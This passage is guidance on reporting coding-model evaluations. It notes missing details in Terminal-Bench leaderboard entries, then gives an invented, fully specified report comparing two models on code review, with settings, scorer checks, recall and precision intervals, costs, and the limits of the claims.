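Coding leaderboards report some details better. Gorinova and colleagues reproduce Terminal-Bench entries that list the harness and its developer, and all but one include a margin of error. The reproduced entries don't show the harness version or the effort setting, so someone trying to repeat the Claude Code result would have to guess both.

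### A model report

The report below is for an invented test. A team that reviews code with model A wants to know whether model B would find more bugs in the same setup.

Both models received this prompt:

> Review this pull request. List every problem that could make the program behave incorrectly, lose data or become less secure, even if you are unsure. Leave out style and naming. For each problem, give the file, the lines, a short explanation, a severity (high, medium or low) and your confidence from 0 to 100. You can search and open any file in the repository.

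| Item | Setting |
|---|---|
| Design | One common harness |
| Tasks | 200 pull requests from 20 repositories, with 400 known bugs; dataset version 1.2 |
| Models | A, version of 14 August 2026; B, version of 30 October 2026; each from its developer's API, with standard safeguards on |
| Harness | In-house reviewer 3.2.0; code and container image published |
| Context | Title, description, whole diff, and the repository with the change applied and later commits removed |
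| Tools | File search and file reading; no code execution or network access |
| Decoding settings | High effort; default temperature; output cap of 64,000 tokens |
| Thinking per review | A: 9,000 tokens on average; B: 14,000 |
| Limits | 40 tool calls and 15 minutes per review; A reached a limit in 3 of 600 reviews, B in 9 |
| Passes and filters | One pass; the harness drops only findings without a valid file path (4 from A and 5 from B) |
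| Tuning | Three prompts tried with both models on 50 pull requests from five other repositories; the team kept the prompt with the highest average recall |
| Scorer | A judge model that didn't see the models' names; at most one finding matched to each bug; version and prompt published |
| Checks on the scorer | People agreed with 94 of 100 sampled decisions; a second judge put B's lead in recall at 5 points |
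| Reruns | Three runs of each model, spread over three days |
| Failed reviews | Refusals and cut-off responses count as reviews with no findings (none from A, two from B) |

The results are averages over the three runs. The ranges are 95% intervals from resampling whole pull requests, and the ranges for precision also allow for error in the hand-checked sample.

| | Model A | Model B | B minus A |
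|---|---|---|---|
| Findings per run | 400 | 432 | +32 |
| Recall | 48% (43 to 53) | 54% (49 to 59) | +6 points (+3 to +9) |
| Recall from the 400 most confident findings | 48% | 53% | +5 points (+2 to +8) |
| Precision | 61% (54 to 68) | 63% (57 to 69) | +2 points (−5 to +9) |
| API cost per review | $0.42 | $0.71 | +$0.29 |
| API cost per known bug found | $0.44 | $0.66 | +$0.22 |

Precision also counts real bugs that were missing from the list of known bugs, estimated from a blind check of 100 unmatched findings per model. Of A's 400 findings, 192 matched a known bug, and 25 of the 100 unmatched findings checked were real, which gives about 244 correct findings. Of B's 432 findings, 216 matched and 26 of the 100 checked were real, which gives about 272.

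The team can claim that, with this harness and prompt at high effort, model B finds about 6 points more of the known bugs than model A on pull requests from these 20 repositories, and costs about 70% more per review. It can't claim that B is the better reviewer in general, because another harness or prompt might suit A better. It also can't claim that the two models are equally precise, since B's precision could plausibly be anywhere from 5 points lower than A's to 9 points higher.
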